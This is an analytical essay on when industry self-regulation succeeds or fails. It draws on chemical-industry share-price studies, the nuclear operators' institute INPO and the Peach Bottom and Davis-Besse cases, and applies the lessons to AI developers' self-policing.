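# When industry self-regulation works, when it fails, and what that means for AI developers

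## What counts as self-regulation

Self-regulation means that the firms in an industry write rules for their own conduct, check that they follow those rules, or punish the firms that don't. The practice is old and common. The American Medical Association gave doctors a code of ethics in 1847. *The FTC and Voluntary Standards* (Miller, 1985) counted some 32,000 privately developed product standards in the United States, for goods from nuts and bolts to nuclear reactors. Governments sometimes also let a company's employees decide whether its product meets the law.

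The results vary widely. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, American nuclear operators founded an institute that sends engineers from each company to inspect the others' plants. A nuclear consultant told E&E News, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that this oversight goes well beyond the public regulator's. At Boeing, employees acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified parts of the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

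In both cases, people paid by the industry did safety checks, so that alone can't explain why one arrangement is well regarded and the other ended in disaster. The explanation now matters in practice to AI companies, several of which agreed with the White House in September 2026 to police their own systems.

### Who writes, who checks, who punishes

The plainest definition comes from the political scientist Virginia Haufler, who writes in Carnegie's *Public and Private Interests in Global Regulation* that self-regulation occurs when the regulated firms design and enforce the rules themselves. That includes a company acting alone, but lawyers usually use a narrower definition. In *Self-Regulation*, Ogus (1997) takes the "self" to be a group and looks for a collective constraint, from a source other than government, that produces results the members would not reach if each followed the market.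 He adds that such arrangements differ in their independence from government and in the legal force of their rules.

Both definitions combine three jobs that different people can do: writing the rules, checking whether firms follow them, and punishing firms that don't. Six arrangements that people often lump together differ in who does each job.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes | Example |
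|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own policy | The firm | The firm | The firm, if anyone | An AI developer's safety framework |
| Industry code | Firms or professionals, through an association | The association, if anyone | The association, by censure or expulsion | The American Medical Association's code of ethics |
| Self-regulatory organisation (SRO) under a public agency | The SRO, with the agency's approval | The SRO | The SRO, with appeal to the agency and the courts | FINRA, for American stockbrokers |
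| Delegated certification | The government | The company's own employees, for the government | The government | The FAA and Boeing on the 737 MAX |
| Third-party audit | The firm, the industry or the government | An outside auditor | Whoever has power to act on the audit | The auditors in the 2026 White House accord |
| Ordinary regulation | The government | Government inspectors | Agencies and courts | Government inspection of drug factories |

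The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is an industry body that does all three jobs and still answers to the state. It writes rules for brokers and can fine or bar them, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has to approve the rules and hears appeals (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

The nuclear institute doesn't fit neatly in any row. Thomas calls it an unsupervised SRO, but nuclear operators also face the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency with its own rules and inspectors. The industry's inspections add to the government's, whereas Boeing employees made findings that FAA staff would otherwise have had to make. Calling both arrangements self-regulation makes this difference easy to miss.

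A third-party audit only checks whether a company follows the rules, so its value also depends on who wrote them and what happens after a bad report. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes the White House accord, under which each AI company sets up internal controls and a team to run them, hires an outside auditor it chooses, and has an independent board committee evaluate the auditor's reports. None of these people can fine the company. Cato, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the accord, raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, could punish a company that broke its public promise.

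A company and the state can also split the jobs more finely than the table shows. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed one such split in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). Under enforced self-regulation, the government compels each company to write safety rules suited to its own business, and an agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. The company pays for its own inspectors. If management overrules them, the company's compliance director must report it to the agency or face criminal liability. The agency audits the inspectors for independence and toughness, and breaking the company's own rules is a legal offence. Braithwaite thought aviation already had part of this model in 1982.

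Rule-writing also never ends, since new cases keep arising that the existing rules don't cover. Grajzl and Murrell (2007), in *Allocating lawmaking powers*, make this central to the choice between self-regulation and government regulation, because whoever holds regulatory authority controls future lawmaking.

### Externality, free riding and capture

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who neither make nor buy the product. The standard example is a factory that pollutes a river and pays nothing to the villages downstream. Haufler observes that companies' voluntary codes increasingly address externalities, which are also the usual justification for government to intervene.

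Free riding is enjoying a benefit without helping to provide it. Ogus describes how it arises where customers can't judge quality before they buy. Sellers share an interest in keeping quality up because they all gain if buyers trust the trade. But each individual seller does better by cutting quality and relying on the others' reputation.

Suppose ten firms sell the same product. A firm that skimps on safety saves $2 million a year but costs the industry $10 million in lost trust, split evenly at $1 million per firm. If only one firm skimps, it gains $1 million and the other nine lose $9 million between them. Every firm has the same incentive, but if all ten skimp, each saves $2 million and loses $10 million. The firms therefore have good reason to set up a body that catches skimpers. If it caught every one, any fine above $1 million would be enough to deter them.

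If the same $10 million loss instead falls on people downwind, who buy nothing from the industry and can't sue it, each firm saves $2 million by skimping and loses nothing, however many others do the same. The firms have no reason to pay for an enforcer, because as a group they are better off without one. Their expertise and character are the same as in the previous example, but they have lost the motive to enforce because other people now bear the loss.

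A regulator is captured when it serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. Government agencies are prone to this. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Role, Limitations and Legitimacy of Regulatory Mechanisms in Market Economies* gives the standard example of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways. It says the interests the commission oversaw soon captured it, and that by the 1960s scholars with widely differing views considered it a failure. The institute campaigns for free markets and has its own reasons to tell that story, but the example is a good reason not to compare real self-regulation with an imaginary perfect agency. Self-regulation does start from a worse position, however. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay as saying that with self-regulation "regulatory capture is there from the outset".

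### The case for letting industry do it

Miller made the standard case for self-regulation while he chaired the FTC. He conceded that a government can always hire technical experts, but thought firms would nearly always notice sooner that a problem needed a rule. He also argued that government rules are hard to get rid of because people in Congress and the agencies come to defend them, whereas firms stop following a private rule that has outlived its use. He added that the industry, rather than the taxpayer, pays for self-regulation.

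The freedom to drop old rules also lets firms abandon useful ones that have become expensive. If the benefit of a rule goes to outsiders, no customer will complain when it is dropped. Miller's market test works best for standards that buyers also want, such as motor-oil grades.

Haufler adds that self-regulation can reach across borders. A company's own code can apply in every country where the company works, which is further than most national regulators can reach. Governments never negotiated a strong and comprehensive international system. The United Nations sponsored negotiations in the 1970s on a code of conduct for multinational companies, but rich and poor countries could not agree on whether it should be binding.

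The best numbers comparing private and government inspections come from Braithwaite, though they are old. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, inspected 45 percent of its members. The following year the SEC inspected only 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association. At an Australian drug factory that Braithwaite visited, the American parent company sent inspectors, usually three, twice a year. They arrived unannounced and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date beforehand.

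Company inspectors can also do things that government inspectors can't. One quality manager suspected that when a drug sample tested weak, his laboratory staff assumed the test was wrong and recorded the sample as full strength. He slipped understrength samples into the batch to see who would report them. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do this.

This evidence measures effort and access, not how many bad drugs or crooked brokers the inspectors stopped. The factory example is a single anecdote from a company that Braithwaite describes as one of the "more reputable" ones.

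### The case against

Braithwaite wrote that companies may be more capable than the state of regulating their business, but are not necessarily more willing. He expected a voluntary programme to stop violations that cost the company money, violations that cost nothing to stop, and a few profitable ones if management wants staff to take the rules seriously. For other violations, he expected companies to ignore their own inspectors' advice, so he wanted the law to back the inspectors.

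Ogus objects that an industry with power over rules will use it to benefit its members. A licence requirement can protect patients from quacks, but it can also keep out competitors and raise prices. Studies he surveys found strong evidence of excess earnings among opticians, lawyers and dentists, and less conclusive evidence for architects and other medical professions. Miller, who favours self-regulation, gives two more examples. The American Medical Association's code banned nearly all advertising by doctors until the FTC took the association to court. In the other case, a member of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers used his position in the society to injure a competitor that made a new boiler safety device, and the Supreme Court held the society liable. The second case is more worrying for safety because a body that sets safety standards was used against a safety improvement.

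Weak sanctions are another common complaint. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the foremost condition for an effective programme is a direct way to sanction firms that break the agreement. Industry associations often lack one, partly because rivals who jointly punish another rival can look like a cartel under competition law. The courts and agencies that guard against the abuses Miller describes therefore also make honest enforcement harder.

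Companies may also use self-regulation to delay legislation. Tuck's review of the research finds that some programmes look like mere public relations, meant to reduce criticism or the threat of regulation. Aram Gavoor, a law professor who favours self-regulation for AI in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, says in a passage quoted by City Journal that companies govern themselves partly to stave off government regulation, and that the threat of such regulation shrinks as their schemes become effective. He sees this as an advantage, and it is one when a scheme works. But legislators can't easily tell whether a scheme works or only looks as if it does until something goes wrong, so an ineffective scheme may delay legislation just as well.

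### A claim to test

These arguments suggest a claim in three parts, each of which the record of real industries could contradict.

Self-regulation tends to work where one firm's failure would severely hurt every firm in the industry. David Victor argues in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that Three Mile Island taught nuclear operators that bad performance by any one of them would destroy public confidence in all of them. Victor sits on the nuclear institute's advisory board, so he is not a neutral source. An industry that faced such a loss and still let its worst firms carry on would count against the claim.

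Self-regulation tends to fail where outsiders bear the harm. The firms may know exactly what is wrong and how to fix it, as in the downwind example, but still have no reason to pay for the fix.

Delegation fails when the regulator can no longer check the company's work. A government that lets a company certify its own product still needs to hear about problems, and it needs people who understand the product well enough to notice when the company gets something wrong. If it loses either, the company is in effect regulating itself, even though the product still carries government approval.

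The legal scholar Stephen Maurer gives a rival account of the role of outsiders in *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2014). He argues that private standards only seem to work where big customers force them on suppliers with high fixed costs and thin margins. These suppliers can't afford to lose a large buyer, so they comply. Once enough buyers insist, suppliers who try to serve the rest lose money. His examples include private food standards in Europe that changed how farmers work in Africa and Australia, and a 97 percent fall in dolphin deaths worldwide.

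The dolphin example shows that self-regulation can work even when the victims are outside the industry. Private standards were not the only pressure on the fleets, though, since American law also restricted imports of tuna caught by netting dolphins. For self-regulation to work in such cases, somebody has to turn the harm into a loss for the firms. In Maurer's cases, big retailers did this because they feared that shoppers would switch brands. Where customers don't care about the harm or never find out about it, that leaves insurers, courts or the government, and they may not act either.

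## When one firm's accident costs every firm

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Other chemical companies had no part in the leak, but it harmed them too. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites contemporary reports that insurers became reluctant to cover anything associated with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. A Dow Chemical vice president recalled learning that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt".

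This kind of shared downside arises largely because outsiders can't tell careful firms from careless ones. Customers avoid the product whoever makes it, and legislators write one rule for everybody. When the US government couldn't work out which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up. Each firm therefore has a stake in its rivals' safety.

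### What a precaution is worth, and to whom

Suppose a precaution costs a firm c dollars a year and lowers its yearly chance of an accident by d. An accident costs the firm L, its rivals a total of S, and people outside the industry H. A firm that counts only its own losses takes the precaution if c is less than d × L. An industry body that counts the losses of all its members wants the firm to take it if c is less than d × (L + S). The precaution is worth taking for society if c is less than d × (L + S + H).

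The following numbers are invented. An industry has five firms, and the precaution cuts one firm's yearly chance of an accident from 3 percent to 2 percent, so d is one percentage point. An accident costs the firm $2 billion, each of its four rivals $1 billion, and outsiders $20 billion.

| Whose losses count | Loss from one accident | Yearly value of the precaution | Worth it at $50 million? | Worth it at $100 million? |
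|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own | $2 billion | $20 million | No | No |
| All five firms' | $6 billion | $60 million | Yes | No |
| Everyone's | $26 billion | $260 million | Yes | Yes |

Self-regulation helps if the precaution costs $50 million, because a lone firm would skip it and an industry body would require it. If it costs $100 million, even an industry body with honest inspectors and unlimited power to fine would not require it, because its members would spend $100 million to save themselves $60 million. Society still loses $160 million a year without the precaution.

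So self-regulation can raise safety from the level that is most profitable for a single firm to the level that is most profitable for the industry, but even with better inspectors it can't raise safety to the level that is best for everyone.

These sums count only average losses, and they treat all of the rivals' lost profit as a loss to society, although some of their customers will spend their money in another industry instead. Neither simplification changes the answer much, because outsiders bear $20 billion of the $26 billion.

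### Why firms police each other

If all five firms take the $50 million precaution, each saves $20 million on its own accidents and $10 million on each rival's. That totals $60 million, so each firm comes out $10 million ahead. But a firm that free rides by dropping its precaution while the other four keep theirs still saves $40 million and pays nothing.

The shared harm from accidents has therefore made nobody safer by itself, but it has given each firm a reason to pay up to $10 million for an enforcer. Skipping the precaution saves a firm $50 million and adds $20 million in expected accident losses, so the expected penalty must exceed $30 million a year to deter it. If inspectors catch only a third of the firms that skip the precaution, the fine must exceed $90 million.

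A firm so large that the scheme would collapse without it is instead choosing between a gain of $10 million and nothing, so it may stay in even while smaller rivals free ride. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006) offers some evidence for this. It followed chemical firms over ten years and found that they seemed to take part in the industry's programme to sustain a benefit to the whole industry, rather than to get one reserved for participants. However, a firm can pay to keep a programme going without taking the precautions it calls for.

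### What share prices show

The model holds only if rivals actually lose money when one firm has an accident. Barnett and King tested this on the American chemical industry. They searched newspapers from 1980 to 2000 for fires, explosions and leaks at chemical plants and refineries, and kept the 92 accidents that had injured or killed someone. For each accident, they took the other firms with chemical operations from a sample of 735 and compared each firm's share price five days later with the price expected from the movement of the whole stock market.

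Bhopal, at the end of 1984, and the launch of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, at the end of 1989 divide the period into three. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share price of a firm with a plant in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 percent. After the programme began, it was negligible.

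The firms that had the accidents lost about 1 percent of their value on average over the full two decades. So in the late 1980s, a rival in the same line of business lost roughly as large a share of its value as the firm at fault typically did. When there are several such rivals of similar size, they lose more combined than the firm itself, as in the invented example.

These figures are less solid than they look. Only 4 percent of the observations date from before Bhopal, so the 0.3 percent figure probably rests on a handful of accidents. Barnett and King left out Bhopal as too extreme, so they measured how investors reacted to ordinary accidents before and after the catastrophe, not what it cost the industry. Rivals' shares rose by an average of 0.14 percent across all firms and accidents, and the losses fell mainly on firms in the same narrow line of business as the firm that had the accident.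 The statistical model also explains only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in returns. This is unsurprising because so much other news moves a share price in a week, but it means the shared loss accounted for little of the movement in these firms' shares.

In the car industry, Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal appears to have hurt other German carmakers too. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimates that damage to the carmakers' shared reputation cut the others' annual sales by 34.6 percent. Some buyers who left Volkswagen switched to those companies, which offset part of the loss. An earlier version of the study put the net loss in the United States at about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. BMW and Mercedes-Benz suffered because they were German, so the firms harmed by one company's scandal may not match the membership of any industry association.

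The reason the shared loss disappeared after 1989 is less clear. Barnett and King found no significant effect of the time since Bhopal, which is evidence against the idea that people were just forgetting it. They also found that the improvement came when the firm at fault belonged to Responsible Care, which suggests that the programme contributed. Members were no better protected than non-members from other firms' accidents. Barnett and King think the most likely explanation is that members gave thousands of plant tours and talked to local officials, so an accident gave the public less new information. They didn't measure this, and couldn't have confirmed it from share prices.

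If they are right, the programme reduced rivals' losses from an accident without necessarily preventing any accidents. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that King's other research found no improvement in members' performance, and that he worries such programmes may gain "undue credence" with regulators.

In the model, an industry also has less reason to be safe when it gets better at reassuring people. Suppose good public relations cut each rival's loss from $1 billion to $250 million. The industry's total loss falls to $3 billion, and the precaution is now worth $30 million to it. An industry body that would have required the precaution at a cost of $50 million no longer does, even though outsiders still stand to lose $20 billion.

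### When rivals gain from the accident

Customers who lose faith in one firm may buy from another. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025), in *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, looked at eight nonfatal events in the first half of 2024, including the door that tore off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. From one day before each event to five days after, Boeing's shares did 6.30 percent worse than expected on average, while Airbus's did 3.86 percent better and those of Embraer, a smaller Brazilian manufacturer, did 3.64 percent better. Four of the events fell between 1 and 11 March, so the averages count some trading days more than once, but the direction was the same in all eight.

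In the invented example, if each of the four rivals gains $500 million from the accident, their gains cancel the firm's $2 billion loss. The precaution is still worth $20 million to the firm but nothing to the industry as a whole, so an industry body would have no financial reason to require it, however little it cost.

Whether an accident hurts or helps a firm's rivals seems to depend on how bad it is. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rival airlines' shares fell after large disasters and rose after crashes with few deaths. A crash can also have both effects at once. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) found signs of passengers switching airlines and of harm to airlines in general. An industry may therefore have good reason to guard against catastrophes but much less reason to care about smaller failures, even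 when these are a warning.

The Boeing incidents did hurt some of the company's customers. Cró and colleagues found that airlines with a large share of Boeing aircraft did 2.21 percent worse than expected, while those with few or none did 1.57 percent better. Unlike the manufacturer's competitors, such buyers have a motive to press it for safety.

### When the loss is larger than the firm

Letting outsiders sue for harm gives a firm a reason to prevent it, but the firm's ability to pay limits that incentive. If courts made the firm in the example pay the outsiders' $20 billion on top of its own $2 billion loss, the precaution would be worth $220 million a year to it, and it would spend the $100 million. But if the firm had only $5 billion, bankruptcy would cap its loss at that amount. The precaution would then be worth only $50 million a year to the firm, so it would skip it.

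*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes people and firms that can cause more harm than they can pay for. A person with $30,000 treats a possible judgment of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, and then spend too little on its safety because it can't lose more than it has. In Shavell's model, when injurers are liable for any harm they cause, those with very few assets take no care, and care rises with wealth.

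The problem shrinks if courts hold a firm liable only when it was careless. In the example, a firm that skips the precaution has a 3 percent yearly chance of losing its whole $5 billion, an expected loss of $150 million. A firm that takes it has a 2 percent chance of an accident and owes the victims nothing, so it expects to lose 2 percent of its own $2 billion, or $40 million. The precaution now saves the firm $110 million, more than its $100 million cost. This depends on courts knowing which precautions a careful firm would take, which is hard to know in a new industry.

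Insurance could help as well, but the firms that most need it have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insures against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium covers money he would never have had to pay. Shavell (2005) therefore examines rules that require minimum assets or insurance before anyone may engage in a dangerous activity. Whether insurance then makes firms more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can check that a safety device is in place and charge less for it. But Shavell notes that if the insurer can't tell how well a utility trains its operators, coverage weakens the utility's motive to train them.

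The same limit applies to a whole industry. If the five firms are worth $5 billion each, they can't lose more than $25 billion between them, so cutting the annual risk of an accident by one percentage point is worth at most $250 million a year to them. That figure stays the same whether outsiders lose $20 billion or $20 trillion. In the worst outcomes people fear from advanced AI, outsiders would lose more than the whole industry is worth.

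Chemical firms set up their programme after Bhopal, and nuclear operators founded their institute after Three Mile Island. Both industries survived the accident and could organise afterwards. Firms in an industry that might not survive a disaster have to organise beforehand, when none of them has yet suffered the loss they are trying to prevent.

### When skipping the precaution pays

Safety often takes time as well as money. Cró and colleagues describe how Boeing, under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo, cut costs and worked to keep the 737 MAX on schedule. Suppose that skipping the $50 million precaution lets a firm launch earlier and take $200 million a year in profit from its rivals. Its net gain from skipping rises from $30 million a year to $230 million, and the penalty needed to deter it rises too.

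The industry as a whole gains nothing from this race, because the $200 million one member gains comes from the other members. If the body covers every competitor, its members should still want the precaution, and may want it more urgently. But if a sixth firm stays outside the body, skips the precaution and takes the $200 million from the five members, each of them loses $40 million. Adding that to the $50 million price, the precaution costs each member $90 million a year and saves it only $60 million, so the members will vote it down.

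So far we have treated the firm as a single decision-maker, but its managers change. With a 3 percent yearly chance of an accident, a manager who skips the precaution and leaves after three years has a 91 percent chance of leaving before an accident happens. By then the firm has saved $150 million, which may have raised the manager's bonus. Managers like this may also sit on the board of the industry body, where they vote on rules that cost money now and mostly benefit their successors. Fining the firm in the year it skips the precaution reaches the manager who made the decision, who will probably have left by the time an accident leads to a fine.

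## Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of the Unit 2 reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict public regulation, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that they fund and whose directors are mostly their chief executives. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company operating a commercial reactor in the United States had belonged to it from the start.

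In his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees found that officials remembered each utility behaving like an "island unto itself" before the accident. The title describes how executives came to feel afterward. *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*, a Reliabilityweb article for engineers, calls that feeling an important part of how the industry changed.

In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for offshore drilling. It wrote that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. Utilities that had done nothing wrong lost that growth too. Utilities also couldn't move or repurpose their reactors, so a second accident could have left them with plants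 that voters would not let them run.

This shared threat gave the utilities a reason to inspect each other, but they still had to build a body that could do it.

### Inspections, grades and a closed room

INPO writes its standards with the utilities' help and sets them above what the law requires. About every two years it has sent a team of roughly 20 people to each site. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third are volunteers from other companies who join for that inspection only. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up its findings and reviewing them with INPO's president. On site, the inspectors watch the operators handle emergencies in a simulator and, where possible, watch them start up or shut down the real plant.

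Public inspectorates often have trouble hiring people who understand the technology, because the companies pay them more. INPO reduces this problem by borrowing engineers from plants and matching industry salaries for its own staff. The borrowed engineers also return to their plants knowing how others do the same job. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million for 104 reactors, or a little under $1 million per reactor.

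Each inspection ends with a grade. INPO began comparing stations for chief executives at a workshop in 1983, and those comparisons grew into a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a plant whose safety margin has shrunk substantially). Around 2010, about 40 percent of grades were 1s, 40 to 50 percent were 2s, and 10 to 15 percent were 3s or 4s.

INPO tells the utility's chief executive the grade in private. Then, once a year, its president gathers all the chief executives, with nobody else present, and reads out the grade of every site. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, which a former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy Award. According to the oil spill commission's research, one chief executive said that the top leaders of the whole industry end up focused on the poor performer.

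The utilities apply the same approach to training. In 1985 they set up an academy under INPO, and a separate board decides whether to accredit each plant's courses for operators, technicians and engineers. No more than two of the five members who hear each case may come from utilities. The board can put a plant's training on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and near misses, removes the plants' names, and shares the lessons with every member. Members promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage.

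### The insurer and the regulator

INPO can't fine anyone. Much of the financial pressure comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that covers utilities for damage to their own plants, decontamination on site and interruptions to power. NEIL's staff read INPO's grades at INPO's office, and top-rated sites pay lower premiums. A utility that leaves INPO has to show NEIL that it has arranged equally good oversight. No utility had tried this by 2011. INPO can also suspend a member, which would make insurance hard to get, but it had never done so by 2007.

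NEIL's premiums reflect the owner's losses, and the federal Price-Anderson Act limits what operators owe to other people after an accident. This matters less than it would in most industries, because a reactor accident bad enough to hurt people nearby will usually wreck the plant first, so an operator that protects its investment also protects much of the public.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, can fine a utility or close a plant. INPO meets it four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. The NRC also relies on some of INPO's work. *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the NRC published in 2026, acknowledges that the accrediting board upholds standards that meet the government's training rule.

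### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, ignored this pressure for years. The best record of this is a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board in January 1988. The utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988), and the NRC later released it under a freedom-of-information request.

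INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they came back early and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", met him privately, and sent another team to check on progress. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors. That autumn INPO saw some improvement and raised the grade to a 4.

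Late in 1986, Philadelphia Electric put six General Electric engineers on the operators' shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers saw operators asleep and told the company's managers. When the managers failed to fix the problem, the engineers went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut on 31 March 1987. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. In interviews for the company's own investigation, interviewees described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

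The oil spill commission gives INPO more credit for the shutdown than Pate did. It writes that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order, whereas Pate, in the letter Austin forwarded, attributed the discovery to the General Electric engineers. Pate's account is more convincing because he had every reason to claim the credit for INPO. The commission also writes that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running after its first 5, about 15 months before the NRC closed it.

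INPO had much more effect once the plant was shut. It formed a five-person industry panel at the chief executive's request to advise on the recovery. The company then sent the NRC a plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate told the board's committee that any improvements were unlikely to last because the approach at headquarters hadn't changed. The NRC's commissioners weren't satisfied either. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that their chairman gave the executives what a spokesman called the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard from him.

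INPO inspected again that September and rated the plant 5 again. When its team presented the findings, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised. In his letter the following January, Pate called the affair an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and complained that the company had punished operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at headquarters. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman.

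Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January and resigned on 3 February. Joseph Paquette, the new chairman and chief executive, later reported to the NRC on the recovery. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989, after a shutdown that cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That sum includes the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history.

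Two years of bad grades and private warnings didn't persuade the managers to change. The shutdown was costing them money every day and they needed the NRC's permission to end it, so INPO's opinion of their recovery plan mattered a great deal. Still, INPO contributed by targeting the executives, while *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) sought penalties against the company and the shift operators.

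### Did the plants become safer?

INPO's own figures show a large improvement. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced by running at full power all year, a measure called the capacity factor. It shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007, the median capacity factor was above 91 percent, and most plants went a full year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

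The fall in shutdowns is the most useful of these numbers for judging safety. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) explains that sudden shutdowns put extreme stress on plant equipment and so raise the risk of a serious accident. The capacity factor is a weaker measure, since a plant that keeps running when it ought to stop will also score well. Operators also raised it after Three Mile Island by extending the planned time between refuelling stops from 12 months to 18. If a stop takes two months, that change alone raises the share of time a plant can run from 86 to 90 percent.

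INPO was also just one of several changes after the accident. The NRC tightened its rules, and operators gained decades of experience with the same machines. Later, mergers and sales concentrated the reactors in fewer companies, and outages became rarer and shorter. Since every American operator joined INPO at the outset, researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they did for the chemical industry's programme.

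No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but meltdowns are so rare that this is weak evidence for self-regulation. If the country averaged one meltdown every 45 years, it would still have a 37 percent chance of going 45 years without one. If it averaged one every 15 years, the chance would be 5 percent.

The drop in automatic shutdowns is too big to dismiss, and regular inspections by expert peers very likely contributed to it. But the figures can't show how much of the drop was due to INPO and how much to the NRC.

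### Davis-Besse and the secret grades

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten a hole in the reactor's thick steel lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the pressure. Both the industry's own inspections and the NRC's had missed the damage.

INPO blamed shortfalls in safety culture and now calls the discovery a defining moment for the industry. It told every plant to study the case and investigate unexplained readings, and by 2007 its teams had checked what each one had done. Incident sharing is meant to prompt such follow-up, but INPO also acknowledges that leaks of this kind had caused notable events since the early 1980s. Its special inspections for boric acid corrosion began in 2003, the year after Davis-Besse.

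INPO wrote in 2007 that no plant had received a 5, the grade that means a substantially reduced safety margin, in over a decade. Davis-Besse therefore never got a 5, even though it had a hole in its reactor lid.

Outsiders can't check how often this happens because INPO doesn't publish its grades or reports. INPO encourages utilities to show their results to the NRC, but people who live near a plant can't see them, and members try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has asked whether a body that the industry pays can be impartial.

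Secrecy may make people in the industry more candid. Operators may admit more to a visiting engineer if their words won't be used in court or printed in a newspaper, and a chief executive may be franker in a closed room. But secrecy also means that the public has to take INPO's word on whether its grades predict trouble. Peach Bottom is one of the few cases where outsiders can read the warnings and see how the company responded.

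### An INPO for offshore oil

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power for AI. The oil industry had an earlier chance to copy INPO. In April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the oil spill commission urged the industry to create its own safety institute to supplement public regulation.

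The commission thought oil companies had the money and the motive to support a safety institute, since a disaster at one company could threaten the whole industry's access to the Gulf. The government also had strong leverage because it controls the seabed where the companies drill and could make membership of the institute a condition of access.

Offshore drilling also differed clearly from nuclear power. Nuclear inspectors visit a limited number of fixed sites with a few well-known designs, while drilling rigs move between wells with different geology. Drilling companies also guard their technology from each other, and Michael Bromwich, then the offshore regulator, warned that they might not want rivals' engineers to see it. Oil executives also wanted assurance that joint safety work wouldn't expose them to competition lawsuits.

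Responsibility was also harder to assign. BP ran the well, but Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the workers who died. Halliburton supplied cement that had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. An institute that inspected only the oil companies would have missed much of what went wrong.

Nuclear operators had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island, so the commission's observation that oil companies were more fragmented is a weaker objection than it looks. But the threat that brought nuclear operators together was probably larger than the one oil companies faced. The American nuclear industry stopped growing for a generation after Three Mile Island, whereas the government suspended deepwater drilling for several months after Deepwater Horizon.

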